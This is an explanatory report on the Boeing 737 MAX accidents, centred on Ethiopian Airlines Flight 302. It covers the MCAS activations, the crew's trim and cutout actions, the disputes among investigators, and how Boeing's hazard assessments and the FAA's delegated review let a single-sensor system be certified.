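Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 08:38 local time on March 10, 2019, with 157 people on board and the captain flying. Both vanes gave normal readings during the takeoff roll, unlike those on the Lion Air flights. At 08:38:44, shortly after liftoff, the left reading dipped to 11.1 degrees, climbed to 35.7 and reached 74.5 within another three-quarters of a second. The right vane never read more than 15.3 degrees, so the difference was 59.2 degrees.

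The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude displays began to read low. He tried twice to engage the autopilot and failed. It engaged on his third attempt, at 08:39:23, but it was also using false data. The left stall management computer had calculated a minimum safe speed higher than the aircraft's actual speed, and EAIB found that the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate toward that speed. The autopilot also trimmed the stabilizer from 5.6 units to 4.6. It disconnected automatically after 32 seconds because the aircraft was not climbing as commanded.

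By then the flaps were retracting at the captain's request. The autopilot disconnected at 08:39:56, and the flaps were fully up at 08:40:00. These were the last two conditions for MCAS to activate, and it did so immediately.

The final report of the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) gives the timing of the commands. The bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), published less than a month after the crash, adds how far the stabilizer moved during the second command. Some times differ between the two reports by up to two seconds, and some positions by up to a tenth of a unit.

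| MCAS command | Stabilizer movement | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40:00, for 9 seconds | From 4.6 units to 2.1 | Pulled with about 90 pounds of force, then trimmed up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 08:40:22, for about 7 seconds | From 2.3 units to 0.4 | Trimmed up for 9 seconds, to 2.3, then cut power to the motor |
| 08:40:43 | None | Pulled on the column |
| 08:43:21, for about 5 seconds | From 2.3 units to 1.0 | Pulled on the column |

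The captain reversed all of MCAS's second command but almost none of its first, so the stabilizer was still 2.3 units below its position before MCAS started when the first officer suggested "stab trim cut-out" and the captain agreed. The cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer further but did not return it to its earlier position.

### Two and a half minutes without electric trim

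With the power off, the pilots had to hold the nose up by force, pulling with an average of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did, so the pitch swung between 7 degrees up and 2 degrees down. The aircraft still climbed overall, from about 1,500 feet above the airfield to 6,200.

The aircraft also sped up. Its engines had stayed at about 94 percent of their rated fan speed since takeoff. The flight management computer had detected that the airspeeds on the two sides disagreed and had stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle. The crew got no alert about this, although the display kept showing "ARM" instead of the usual "N1." The right-hand airspeed was 332 knots when the crew cut power to the electric trim. It passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots at 08:41:21, then settled between 360 and 375 knots.

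At 08:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it by hand. The voice recorder picked up a sound like the handle of a trim wheel folding out, and a few seconds later the first officer said that was not working either. According to the preliminary report, the stabilizer drifted slightly in the wrong direction during this period, from 2.3 units to 2.1. The crew asked to return to the airport and began a right turn. At 08:42:54, while checking the caution lights, both pilots said "left alpha vane," another name for the left angle-of-attack sensor.

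### The return of electric trim

At 08:43:04 the captain said the pitch was not enough, and a few seconds later he said "put them up." A click followed that sounded like the cutout switches moving back to normal. At 08:43:11, about 32 seconds before the recordings ended, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches. The crew also tried again to engage the autopilot, but it did not engage.

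The two inputs raised the stabilizer by only 0.2 units. By the preliminary report's timing, MCAS activated about five seconds after they ended, and it moved the stabilizer down by 1.3 units. That was about half as far as the first command, which is consistent with the lower limit MCAS applied at higher Mach numbers. But the aircraft was now flying at about 367 knots, up from 267 at the first activation. Since the force on the tail grows with the square of speed, 1.3 units at 367 knots had about the same effect as 2.5 units at 267.

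The pilots had been holding the nose roughly level. Toward the end of the command, their combined pull fell from 100 pounds to 78 over 3.5 seconds. In that time the nose went from half a degree above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it, and the descent steepened from 100 feet per minute to more than 5,000. The pilots then pulled harder, but the nose kept dropping. Their force peaked at 110 pounds according to the summary of EAIB's final report, and at 180 according to the report's detailed history of the flight. When the recordings stopped at 08:43:44, the aircraft was pitched more than 40 degrees down and traveling at about 500 knots.

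### Why sources count the activations differently

Counts of MCAS activations vary because the flight recorder has no signal that shows when MCAS is active. According to EAIB, investigators inferred activations by looking for a nose-down command from the flight control computer while the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, with the stabilizer moving at 0.27 degrees per second. If the pilots had just trimmed, the command also had to come five seconds after they stopped.

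On Ethiopian 302, four commands meet this test, but the third did not move the stabilizer because the cutout switches were off. The recorder does not register the position of those switches either, but it registers the computer's commands whether or not the motor has power, so a command without movement indicates that the crew had cut the power. A source may therefore report three activations or four, depending on whether it counts movements or commands.

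KNKT's timeline for Lion Air 610 lists 26 commands from 06:25:27 until the end, 21 while the captain was flying and five after the handover. The earlier 10-second input at 06:22:33 brings the total to 27. KNKT does not label that input as MCAS, but it began when the flaps were fully up and moved the stabilizer about as far as a full MCAS command would. The count excludes automatic inputs made while the flaps were extended, because MCAS could not operate then and they probably came from the ordinary Speed Trim System. The common description of more than 20 inputs in about six minutes refers to the final, unbroken series.

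### What went wrong with the Ethiopian sensor?

Investigators disagree about why the left sensor on Ethiopian 302 failed. According to FlightGlobal, the EAIB believes the sensor malfunctioned "most likely" because of a "power quality problem." In the EAIB's account, electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production made the sensor's heater fail, and the sensor then gave false values. The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off.

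The EAIB rejected a bird strike because a search of the runway area found neither the vane nor a bird. The NTSB considered this weak evidence, according to Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*. The search took place eight days after the crash, by which time any remains could have disappeared. The flight data also put the aircraft above taxiway D at the moment of the supposed strike, which narrows down where debris would have fallen.

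The aircraft's maintenance log provides some support for an electrical problem. In December 2018, pilots reported erratic airspeed and altitude readings and said the aircraft had rolled while the autopilot was on. But according to the preliminary report, none of these faults came back after maintenance.

The NTSB's explanation fits the flight data better. Losing the vane would account for both the reading that jumped to 74.5 degrees in under a second and the heater fault at almost the same moment. In the preliminary report's timeline, the angle reading went wrong first, the caution light came on two seconds later, and the recorded state of the heater changed four seconds after that. The order is only suggestive, because the events are so close together and the recorder may not sample every signal equally often.

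A heater failure would also be an odd cause of such a large error, because ice was unlikely to form at the airport's temperature of about 16°C. An electrical fault could have corrupted the resolvers' signals directly, but the air data unit's checks would probably have marked the data as failed. Without the vane, the evidence for a bird strike remains indirect.

The two agencies do agree on what the false reading did. EAIB gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to an erroneous angle-of-attack (AoA) reading, in a statement reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. In both accidents, the other vane was working, and the two vanes' readings differed by far more than the threshold for an AOA DISAGREE message.

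## Could the pilots have overruled MCAS?

The pilots could overrule MCAS by trimming the nose back up with their thumb switches and then cutting power to the trim motor. The order mattered because a crew that cut the power while the stabilizer was still badly out of trim could correct it only with the hand-turned wheel, which could be too stiff to turn at high speed. Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would also have stopped MCAS. But MCAS was largely unknown before the Lion Air accident, as Aviation Week notes, so the two Lion Air crews had no reason to use either to stop it.

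### Trimming back with the thumb switches

In simulator trials for the Lion Air investigation, KNKT found that the aircraft remained controllable as long as the crew kept countering MCAS with the thumb switches. The captain of Lion Air 610 did this for about five minutes. But the switches alone could not stop MCAS permanently, because it could start again each time he released them.

Pilots did not have to know about MCAS to use the trim switches, because they routinely trim to relieve a heavy column. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, took part in the Ethiopian investigation. According to its comments on the final report, crews in the investigation's simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed, though they recognized that this was not very common in normal flight. At the rate the switches moved the stabilizer on Ethiopian 302, undoing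 a full 2.5-degree MCAS command takes about 12 seconds, and a pilot used to short corrections might let go well before then.

### The runaway stabilizer checklist

Boeing's procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself is the runaway stabilizer checklist. In outline, the pilots:

1. hold the control column firmly;
2. disengage the autopilot, and control the pitch with the column and the thumb switches;
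3. disengage the autothrottle;
4. set both cutout switches to CUTOUT if the stabilizer keeps moving;
5. grasp and hold the trim wheel if it still keeps moving;
6. trim the aircraft by turning the wheel by hand.

Pilots have to know the checklist's first five steps from memory. It applies when the stabilizer moves continuously without the pilots commanding it, as it would if an electrical fault kept the motor running. MCAS moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds or less at a time, and stopped whenever a pilot trimmed with the thumb switches. A pilot who pulled back on the control column and pressed the switches would see the movement stop, and could reasonably conclude that there was no runaway.

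The stabilizer movement also resembled something pilots saw on normal flights. KNKT's simulator team observed that MCAS with the flaps up behaved much like the Speed Trim System with the flaps down, and moved the stabilizer at the same rate. One difference was that pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. To recognize this as a clue, a pilot would have had to remember that the column cutout existed and notice that it was not working while the stick shaker was running.

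The runaway stabilizer checklist worked for the pilots of Lion Air 043. According to the NTSB, they carried it out along with the checklists for unreliable airspeed and altitude disagreement, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

Setting the cutout switches on the MAX also disabled the thumb switches. The *Interim report* (2020) from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gives the labels on the two cutout switches as PRI and B/U, for primary and backup. On the 737 NG, unlike on the MAX, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic trim, so pilots could in principle stop it and still use their thumb switches.

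### Why the trim wheel could be too stiff to turn

A long screw holds the front edge of the stabilizer, and the whole surface pivots around a hinge further back. When the stabilizer is too far nose-down, the oncoming air pushes its front edge up. If the pilot pulls back to compensate, the raised elevator pushes the rear of the tail down, which also tends to lift the front edge. The pilot must turn the trim wheel against both loads to bring the front edge down, so holding the nose up with the column makes the wheel harder to turn.

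Ethiopia's investigators measured the force on a test rig that reproduced the 737's flight controls. Magnis (2020), in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, copied out the results:

| Condition | Force on the wheel | What the participants found |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9.3 pounds | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 pounds | A little harder, but possible with one hand |
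| 340 knots, in trim | 21 pounds | Jerky, with enough strain to affect speech |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |

The first three results fit F = F₀ + kV², where F₀ is the force needed on the ground and kV² is the air load at speed V. The air load was 5.7 pounds at 250 knots. Scaling it by the square of the speed gives a total force of about 20 pounds at 340 knots, close to the 21 the rig recorded. The participants found the wheel harder to turn in this condition than in a training simulator, so a pilot who had practiced only in the simulator might have expected an easier task.

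The rig could not reproduce the Ethiopian flight because it allowed a mistrim of no more than 1.5 units. The interim report puts the flight's mistrim at 2.5 units when the aircraft was at 340 knots. The force needed to turn the wheel rose from 21 pounds in trim to about 35 pounds at 1.5 units. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach about 44 pounds at 2.5 units. The aircraft then accelerated beyond 360 knots, which would have increased the force further. One unit takes 15 turns of the wheel, so correcting the whole mistrim required nearly 40 turns.

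Pilots in a full-flight training simulator also rated how far they could turn the trim wheel at three speeds and three trim errors, which correspond to stabilizer positions of 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 units. At 4.5 units and 220 knots, they managed two turns with some difficulty. At 2.5 units, close to the 2.3 units at which the Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, they could not complete one turn at 220 knots and could not move the wheel at all at 250 or 300.

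These results support the Ethiopian 302 first officer's statement that the wheel was not working. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, written before the EAIB published its cockpit transcript, questioned whether he meant the wheel or the thumb switch when he spoke of trimming "manually." The sound of the wheel's handle folding out suggests that he meant the wheel. The captain then told him to "keep with me," apparently asking for help pulling the column. The first officer needed both hands for the wheel, so he could not turn it and help the captain pull at the same time.

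Boeing's manuals for early 737s described a way to reduce the load on the trim wheel, a maneuver pilots call the roller coaster. The pilot raises the nose well above the horizon, then eases the pull on the column. This reduces the load from the elevator, so the crew can more easily wind in nose-up trim while the nose drops. They then pull up and repeat until the aircraft is in trim.

The forum member Magnis was answering pointed out that this technique takes altitude. The Ethiopian aircraft was never more than about 6,200 feet above the airfield while the trim power was off. Easing the pull was also dangerous with so much nose-down trim. The BEA reported that the nose dropped within seconds when the pilots' pull weakened near the end of the flight, although MCAS had also just added more nose-down trim. A crew could have used the technique only if they already knew it and had enough height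 to recover from each drop.

### Flaps and autopilot

Extending the flaps disabled MCAS and kept electric trim available. In one of KNKT's simulator cases, the crew left the flaps in their takeoff position, completed the airspeed and altitude checklists and returned to Jakarta without significant difficulty, despite the false AoA reading. But the flaps can't be extended safely above a certain speed, and the Ethiopian crew were flying at 332 knots, far above that limit, by the time they cut power to the trim motor.

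Engaging the autopilot also disabled MCAS, but this was a poor way to stop it because the autopilot relied on the same false data. On Ethiopian 302, the crew had selected 238 knots, but the BEA found that the autopilot's false minimum speed was above 340 knots and that the aircraft descended at 1,400 feet per minute. The procedures for a stall warning, unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer all require pilots to turn the autopilot off.

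The Ethiopian captain asked for the autopilot again just after the crew restored electric trim. He may have known by then that MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. But he had repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot before MCAS first activated, so he may simply have wanted help flying the aircraft.

### What Boeing and the FAA told crews in November 2018

Boeing issued a bulletin to MAX operators on November 6, 2018, eight days after the Lion Air accident. The next day, the FAA made the instructions mandatory for US operators through Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-23-51. Both documents warned that a false angle-of-attack (AoA) reading could cause nose-down trim in increments lasting up to 10 seconds. They listed the signs, including a stick shaker on one side, the airspeed and altitude messages, and an autopilot that would not engage. If any of these signs appeared and the stabilizer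 moved nose-down without a command, crews were to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

Boeing's bulletin partly solved the problem of recognizing the fault, because crews no longer had to wait for the trim to move continuously. It also warned that the trim could start again five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switches.

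The instructions were less clear about the order of the steps. A note after the list of signs said pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before they moved the cutout switches. This was the most important step on a fast, badly trimmed aircraft, but the wording made it optional. Neither document explained that the manual trim wheel might be nearly impossible to turn if the crew cut power to the electric trim too early and the aircraft then accelerated.

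Neither document named MCAS or mentioned that it worked only with the flaps up. Boeing gave operators both facts in a separate message on November 10, which described the system but added no procedure that used the flaps. Regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass the instructions on to pilots, but Aviation Week notes that they did not require formal training.

### Flying the failure in a simulator

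KNKT ran its simulator trials from December 3 to 6, 2018, after these instructions had come out. Investigators from KNKT and the NTSB, with representatives of the FAA, Boeing, Lion Air and Indonesia's aviation regulator, used Boeing's engineering simulator. They set it up as a 737 MAX weighing 63,974 kilograms and taking off from Jakarta in weather similar to that of the accident, with the captain flying.

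In one case, MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps, and they worked through the airspeed, altitude and runaway stabilizer checklists, as the crew of Lion Air 043 did. MCAS made the aircraft harder to fly, but the runaway stabilizer procedure solved the problem, and the crew planned to return to Jakarta using manual trim.

Another case reproduced Lion Air 610. The pilots first trimmed enough to counter MCAS, then made only short inputs, as on the accident flight. The nose-down trim accumulated until they could not maintain altitude even by pulling on the column. They also struggled to complete the airspeed checklist while countering MCAS and answering recreated calls from air traffic control. On the accident flight, the crew had asked the controller for their altitude, and his answer could have misled them. The figure on his radar almost certainly came from the aircraft's own instruments,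 so it was not an independent check.

When pilots tried to hold the aircraft level without trimming back, one MCAS activation already required a significant pull on the control column. One participant had the impression that two activations made the column too heavy, but KNKT does not give a measured force for this.

The trials showed that the procedure could stop MCAS, but they were a poor test of whether an unprepared crew would find the procedure in time, because the participants knew what they had come to study and the investigators told them which checklists to complete. KNKT does not report how many pilots took part or how long they took to respond.

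Ethiopia's investigators recreated the forces on Ethiopian 302. FlightGlobal reports that two pilots pulling together could raise the nose by 5 to 10 degrees, but the investigators described the effort as "unbearable for the duration held."

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The three investigating agencies agree that MCAS had a central role in the Ethiopian accident but disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. In its probable cause statement, quoted by AeroInside, the EAIB calls the activation of MCAS "unrecoverable," and the contributing factors it lists concern the design of MCAS and Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

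The EAIB's strongest point is how much the crew did right. The pilots had been dealing with a stick shaker since liftoff, yet they identified the trim as the problem and cut its power less than 40 seconds after MCAS first activated. They then tried to turn the trim wheel by hand, as the directive required, but could not. The plane's high speed made the wheel too stiff, and the same false AoA reading had contributed to that speed by preventing the autothrottle from reducing thrust after takeoff.

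The EAIB also argues that the conflicting warnings could have caused "a total loss of understanding," and that this explains why the pilots did not follow every procedure. It adds that Boeing's stall training did not cover a stall warning during departure, and that pilots usually trained with the autothrottle already off. The crew might therefore not have thought to disconnect it.

The BEA focuses on the roughly 75 seconds before MCAS activated. When the stick shaker started, the crew should have disengaged both the autopilot and the autothrottle from memory. When the airspeed readings disagreed, they should also have turned off the flight directors, set the nose at 10 degrees and set the engines to 80 percent of their rated fan speed. Instead, they left the engines at about 94 percent and kept trying to engage the autopilot. With less thrust, the aircraft would have gained speed more slowly,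 and the column and the wheel would have been easier to move when MCAS activated. The checklist was not designed to counter MCAS, but completing it before retracting the flaps would also have delayed the first activation.

The failure to reduce thrust is the hardest of these omissions to excuse. The overspeed warning sounded continuously from 08:41:20, and the transcript shows the captain and the first officer both mentioning speed within seconds, but neither reduced the thrust. They may have had a reason to hesitate, since reducing power on engines mounted below the wing lowers the nose. But the speed was making it steadily harder to hold the nose up.

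The NTSB considered the crew's minimal use of electric trim the central failure. It concluded that existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane" despite the nose-down commands. The stabilizer's movements support this. Pressing the thumb switches for another 11 seconds would have removed the 2.3 units of nose-down trim that remained when the crew cut power to the electric trim, and MCAS could not have interfered while the captain was pressing the switches.

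However, the captain may not have stopped trimming by choice. According to the BEA, the crew used the cutout switches during his nine-second nose-up input. The flight recorder registers a pilot's trim command only while both cutout switches are in the normal position, according to the interim report. The recorded input would therefore end when the first officer cut the power, even if the captain was still pressing his trim switch. If he was, the crew ended their most effective response to MCAS by following the step that the directive emphasized most.

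Restoring the power broke the instruction to leave the switches in CUTOUT, but it gave the crew another opportunity because the thumb switches worked again. The pilots' two brief trim inputs moved the stabilizer by 0.2 units at around 367 knots, so the motor was still working against the load. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes resisting MCAS as eventually impossible with either the column or electric trim, but the flight data do not clearly support this for electric trim. A longer input might have saved the aircraft, and the recordings do not show why the pilots trimmed so briefly.

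The agencies also disagree about how well the airline had prepared its crews. Ethiopian Airlines sent out the November instructions through Logipad, an electronic document system, and the EAIB concluded that the pilots knew about them. The BEA objects that the airline had no way to check through Logipad whether pilots had read and understood the instructions. It also notes that the first officer had flown only 300 hours in total, and suggests that events overwhelmed him from the moment the stick shaker started.

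The EAIB maintains that the airspeed and altitude disagreement messages never appeared. The BEA and the NTSB calculated that the messages must have appeared, and simulator tests supported that conclusion. Since neither pilot mentioned the messages, the two agencies consider it more likely that the crew did not notice them. They also accuse the EAIB of removing passages about the crew's performance from the cockpit transcript, which weakens any defense of the crew that relies on the published version.

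Broderick noted in *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* that the EAIB's 2020 report gave no insight into the crew's actions beyond their handling of MCAS. In December 2022, the NTSB (2022) published its own comments because the EAIB's final report contained only a link to an outdated version of them. The NTSB wanted the investigation to examine how airlines teach pilots about the effect of speed on the trim wheel, and blaming only MCAS leaves that gap in training unexamined.

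The crew's mistakes still do not excuse the design. A safeguard that depends on pilots has to work for the people who fly the aircraft, including an inexperienced first officer facing false warnings. The NTSB agrees that design protections "must adequately account for expected human behavior." Boeing had relied on pilots to recognize and correct a false MCAS activation. Three crews faced one in service, and the only crew that landed had a third pilot in the cockpit.

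## Why was a system that relied on one sensor certified?

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, although MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack vane at a time. Boeing had graded a false MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, the second lowest of four grades, which did not require a second sensor. Boeing chose that grade because it expected pilots to recognize the unwanted trim within seconds and correct it. Its simulator tests seemed to support this expectation, but they left out the stick shaker and the other alerts that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off.

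### How a hazard grade decides whether one sensor is enough

US rules require that the more harm a failure would do, the rarer it must be. Manufacturers usually show this through a safety assessment, which includes a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the ways each function can fail and grade each failure by its effects. The grade then determines how reliable the equipment has to be. The NTSB names the four grades Boeing used. The probability ceilings below are the customary ones for airliners:

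| Grade | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

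For a catastrophic failure there is a further condition: no single fault may cause it, however unlikely that fault is.

Suppose a vane gives a falsely high reading once in 200,000 flight hours. If MCAS uses only that vane, it activates falsely no more often, which is within the limit for a failure classed as major. If the failure were classed as hazardous, the vane would be 50 times too unreliable. If it were classed as catastrophic, Boeing could not have relied on a single vane, however reliable.

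Boeing rated two hazards involving "uncommanded MCAS" as major in normal flight. One was that MCAS would move the stabilizer by the full amount its software allowed, as it did on the accident flights.

### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions about pilots in the hazard assessments for flight controls on all its aircraft. They included the following:

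- Pilots would readily recognize an unwanted control movement and could counter it by using the controls normally, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately relieve heavy control forces by retrimming, or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

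These assumptions agreed with the FAA's rules and guidance. In its flight test guide, the agency told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces, so those forces would not last long.

In 2019 Boeing gave the NTSB three reasons for grading the hazard as major. First, pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column getting heavier. Second, they could return to level flight using either the column alone or the trim. Third, if the nose-down trim continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow that procedure. The second reason holds only for a small mistrim, and the third doesn't account for the pauses between MCAS commands.

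The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even on Lion Air 043, the captain countered several commands before he used the cutout switches. He then restored the power, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the power again.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), says FAA guidance presumed that pilots could recognize a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) refers to a three-second reaction time, which may not include the time needed to recognize the problem. The Committee quotes the Review panel's findings that it could find no studies supporting the FAA's figures and that pilots in real accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

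MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full 2.5-degree command takes about nine seconds. A pilot who reacted in the four seconds Boeing assumed would have stopped the first command at about 1.1 degrees, less than halfway through, but neither accident crew stopped it that early.

### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence in 2012 that some pilots might respond more slowly. In a simulator, the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, the maneuver for which Boeing first designed MCAS. According to the Committee, good teamwork helped one test pilot recognize and counter the runaway in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic," because the crew could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

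On November 1, 2012, an engineer asked two test pilots whether to grade the failure "hazardous" or "catastrophic." It would be hazardous if training and knowledge of the system would make pilots respond quickly enough, and catastrophic if some pilots would not recognize it in time. Boeing settled on hazardous for the wind-up turn and major, a less severe grade, for normal flight. Airline pilots almost never fly wind-up turns, which is presumably why a single sensor was acceptable for that case despite the higher grade.

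Six internal Boeing documents issued between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result. The Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it, and Boeing found no record of sharing the documents. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, told the Committee's staff that they had not known about the result.

This test showed that the hazard grade depended on how quickly pilots reacted, and that a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time. It does not prove that one false activation in level flight would have been catastrophic, because the aircraft was in a demanding turn and the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot reacted, whereas a single MCAS command stopped at a set limit. Boeing could have responded to the result by measuring reaction times in a larger group of airline pilots, or by choosing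 a design that did not depend on a quick response.

### What the simulator tests left out

To check the hazard grades, Boeing had pilots fly in an engineering simulator while the stabilizer moved at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose go down, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to this movement, regardless of its cause.

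The tests therefore did not include a false angle-of-attack reading or its other effects, such as the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude disagreement messages. The safety assessment of the stabilizer trim did not cover these effects either.

This made the fault much easier to diagnose, because no other problem drew the pilot's attention away from the trim. The accident crews had to decide which of several apparent problems to address first. The tests could show whether pilots were able to correct unwanted trim, but not how long they would take to notice it among other warnings, or whether they would choose the runaway stabilizer checklist over the one for unreliable airspeed.

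Boeing's approach makes some sense if several faults can cause the same movement, because one test can then cover them all. But a false AoA reading was an obvious way to trigger MCAS, and it always affected other systems too. In a statement the NTSB (2019) issued with its recommendations, Robert Sumwalt, then its chairman, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced.

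FAA guidance let all manufacturers, not only Boeing, assume that pilots would respond correctly, and it did not clearly tell manufacturers to consider how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry warned that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require manufacturers to use them.

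The agency made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019:

1. Require Boeing to reconsider the MAX assessments that assumed an immediate, correct response from pilots, taking every possible alert into account, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require the same for all other airliners certified in the US.
3. Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own processes.
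4. Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures.
5. Build those methods into FAA rules and guidance.
6. Develop design standards for systems that help pilots find the underlying fault and the most urgent action.
7. Require such systems on airliners.

Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that KNKT had repeated all seven recommendations in its final report on Lion Air 610. Under the recommendations, manufacturers could still rely on pilots but should test whether that reliance is justified.

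### How Boeing reassessed the more powerful MCAS

The decision in March 2016 to let MCAS move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees made the pilots' response time more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have reached its original limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have faced the same mistrim as one who took four. With the new limit, the slower pilot would face more than twice as much mistrim as the faster one.

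According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the revised MCAS in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard grade should stay the same. But the NTSB found no sign that any of Boeing's simulator tests had included the alerts.

Boeing did not bring the rest of the safety analysis fully up to date. According to the Committee, the company acknowledged several gaps in its December 2018 presentation to the FAA:

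- The hazard table still described MCAS with its earlier, preliminary limits.
- Engineers had completed the analysis of single and multiple failures before the redesign, and did not repeat it.
- They had identified a false reading from one vane as a possible failure but, relying on engineering judgment, had not analyzed it there.
- They had not simulated the loss of one vane followed by a false reading from the other, because they considered that combination extremely improbable.

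Boeing maintained that none of this violated its procedures or FAA regulations. In an unfinished review in early 2019, the FAA also found no violations, but judged that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment alone. The Committee concluded that complying with the rules did not guarantee a safe aircraft.

Boeing's own leaders also gave the redesign limited scrutiny. Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He told the Committee's staff that engineers reported to the heads of their technical departments rather than directly to him.

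### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but its technical staff did not fully understand how it worked. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that examined how this happened, found that MCAS was not evaluated as "a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). Boeing had spread information about MCAS across different documents and discussions with separate groups at the FAA.

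The Committee also quotes the panel's findings that those documents did not make the FAA's technical staff aware of MCAS's structure, its inputs or the limits of its authority, and that Boeing failed to update the certification plans and some of the safety documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

The FAA had meanwhile handed over much of the review. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees then checked compliance on the agency's behalf. The FAA at first kept approval of the stabilizer safety analysis for itself, but in December 2016, a month after receiving a new version, it accepted the document and delegated approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a revision of the flight control computer's safety analysis because some information needed correcting, but at the same time let Boeing approve the final version. Polek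 (2019), in *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, reports that the panel concluded the FAA's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS had left it unable to judge Boeing's proposals properly.

The FAA uses issue papers to examine unusual features of a design. The MAX's certification produced 88 of them, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that the FAA would probably have required one if its staff had fully understood how MCAS used the stabilizer. It thought the paper would probably have revealed the central danger, which was that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

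Boeing rejects the claim that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the Committee, the company wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, by name, and had called it new. It also said that it had told regulators many times about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version during certification flights. The Committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS and mentioned the new speed range in some communications. But FAA staff who saw MCAS respond correctly in flight would not have learned from this what it would do with a false AoA reading.

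The Committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which Republican members called "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgments of motive. Its account of the fragmented review is better supported, because it relies on Boeing's own documents and agrees with the international panel's findings.

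### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades such training from Level A, which can consist of reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. The MAX program aimed for no more than Level B, which pilots can complete with a computer course and a test. The Committee reports that in May 2013 Teal listed a change caused by the addition of MCAS among the risks to this goal.

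That month, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes of their meeting, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized it as a new function. They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A related entry in a Boeing database gave cost as a reason: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." A Boeing employee who did certification work for the FAA approved the plan.

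The team did decide to keep using the name MCAS, as Boeing pointed out in its reply to the Committee, but it also accepted the plan for describing the system externally. That description was technically accurate but misleading, because MCAS had a different purpose from the rest of the Speed Trim System and Boeing had never before installed it on a commercial aircraft.

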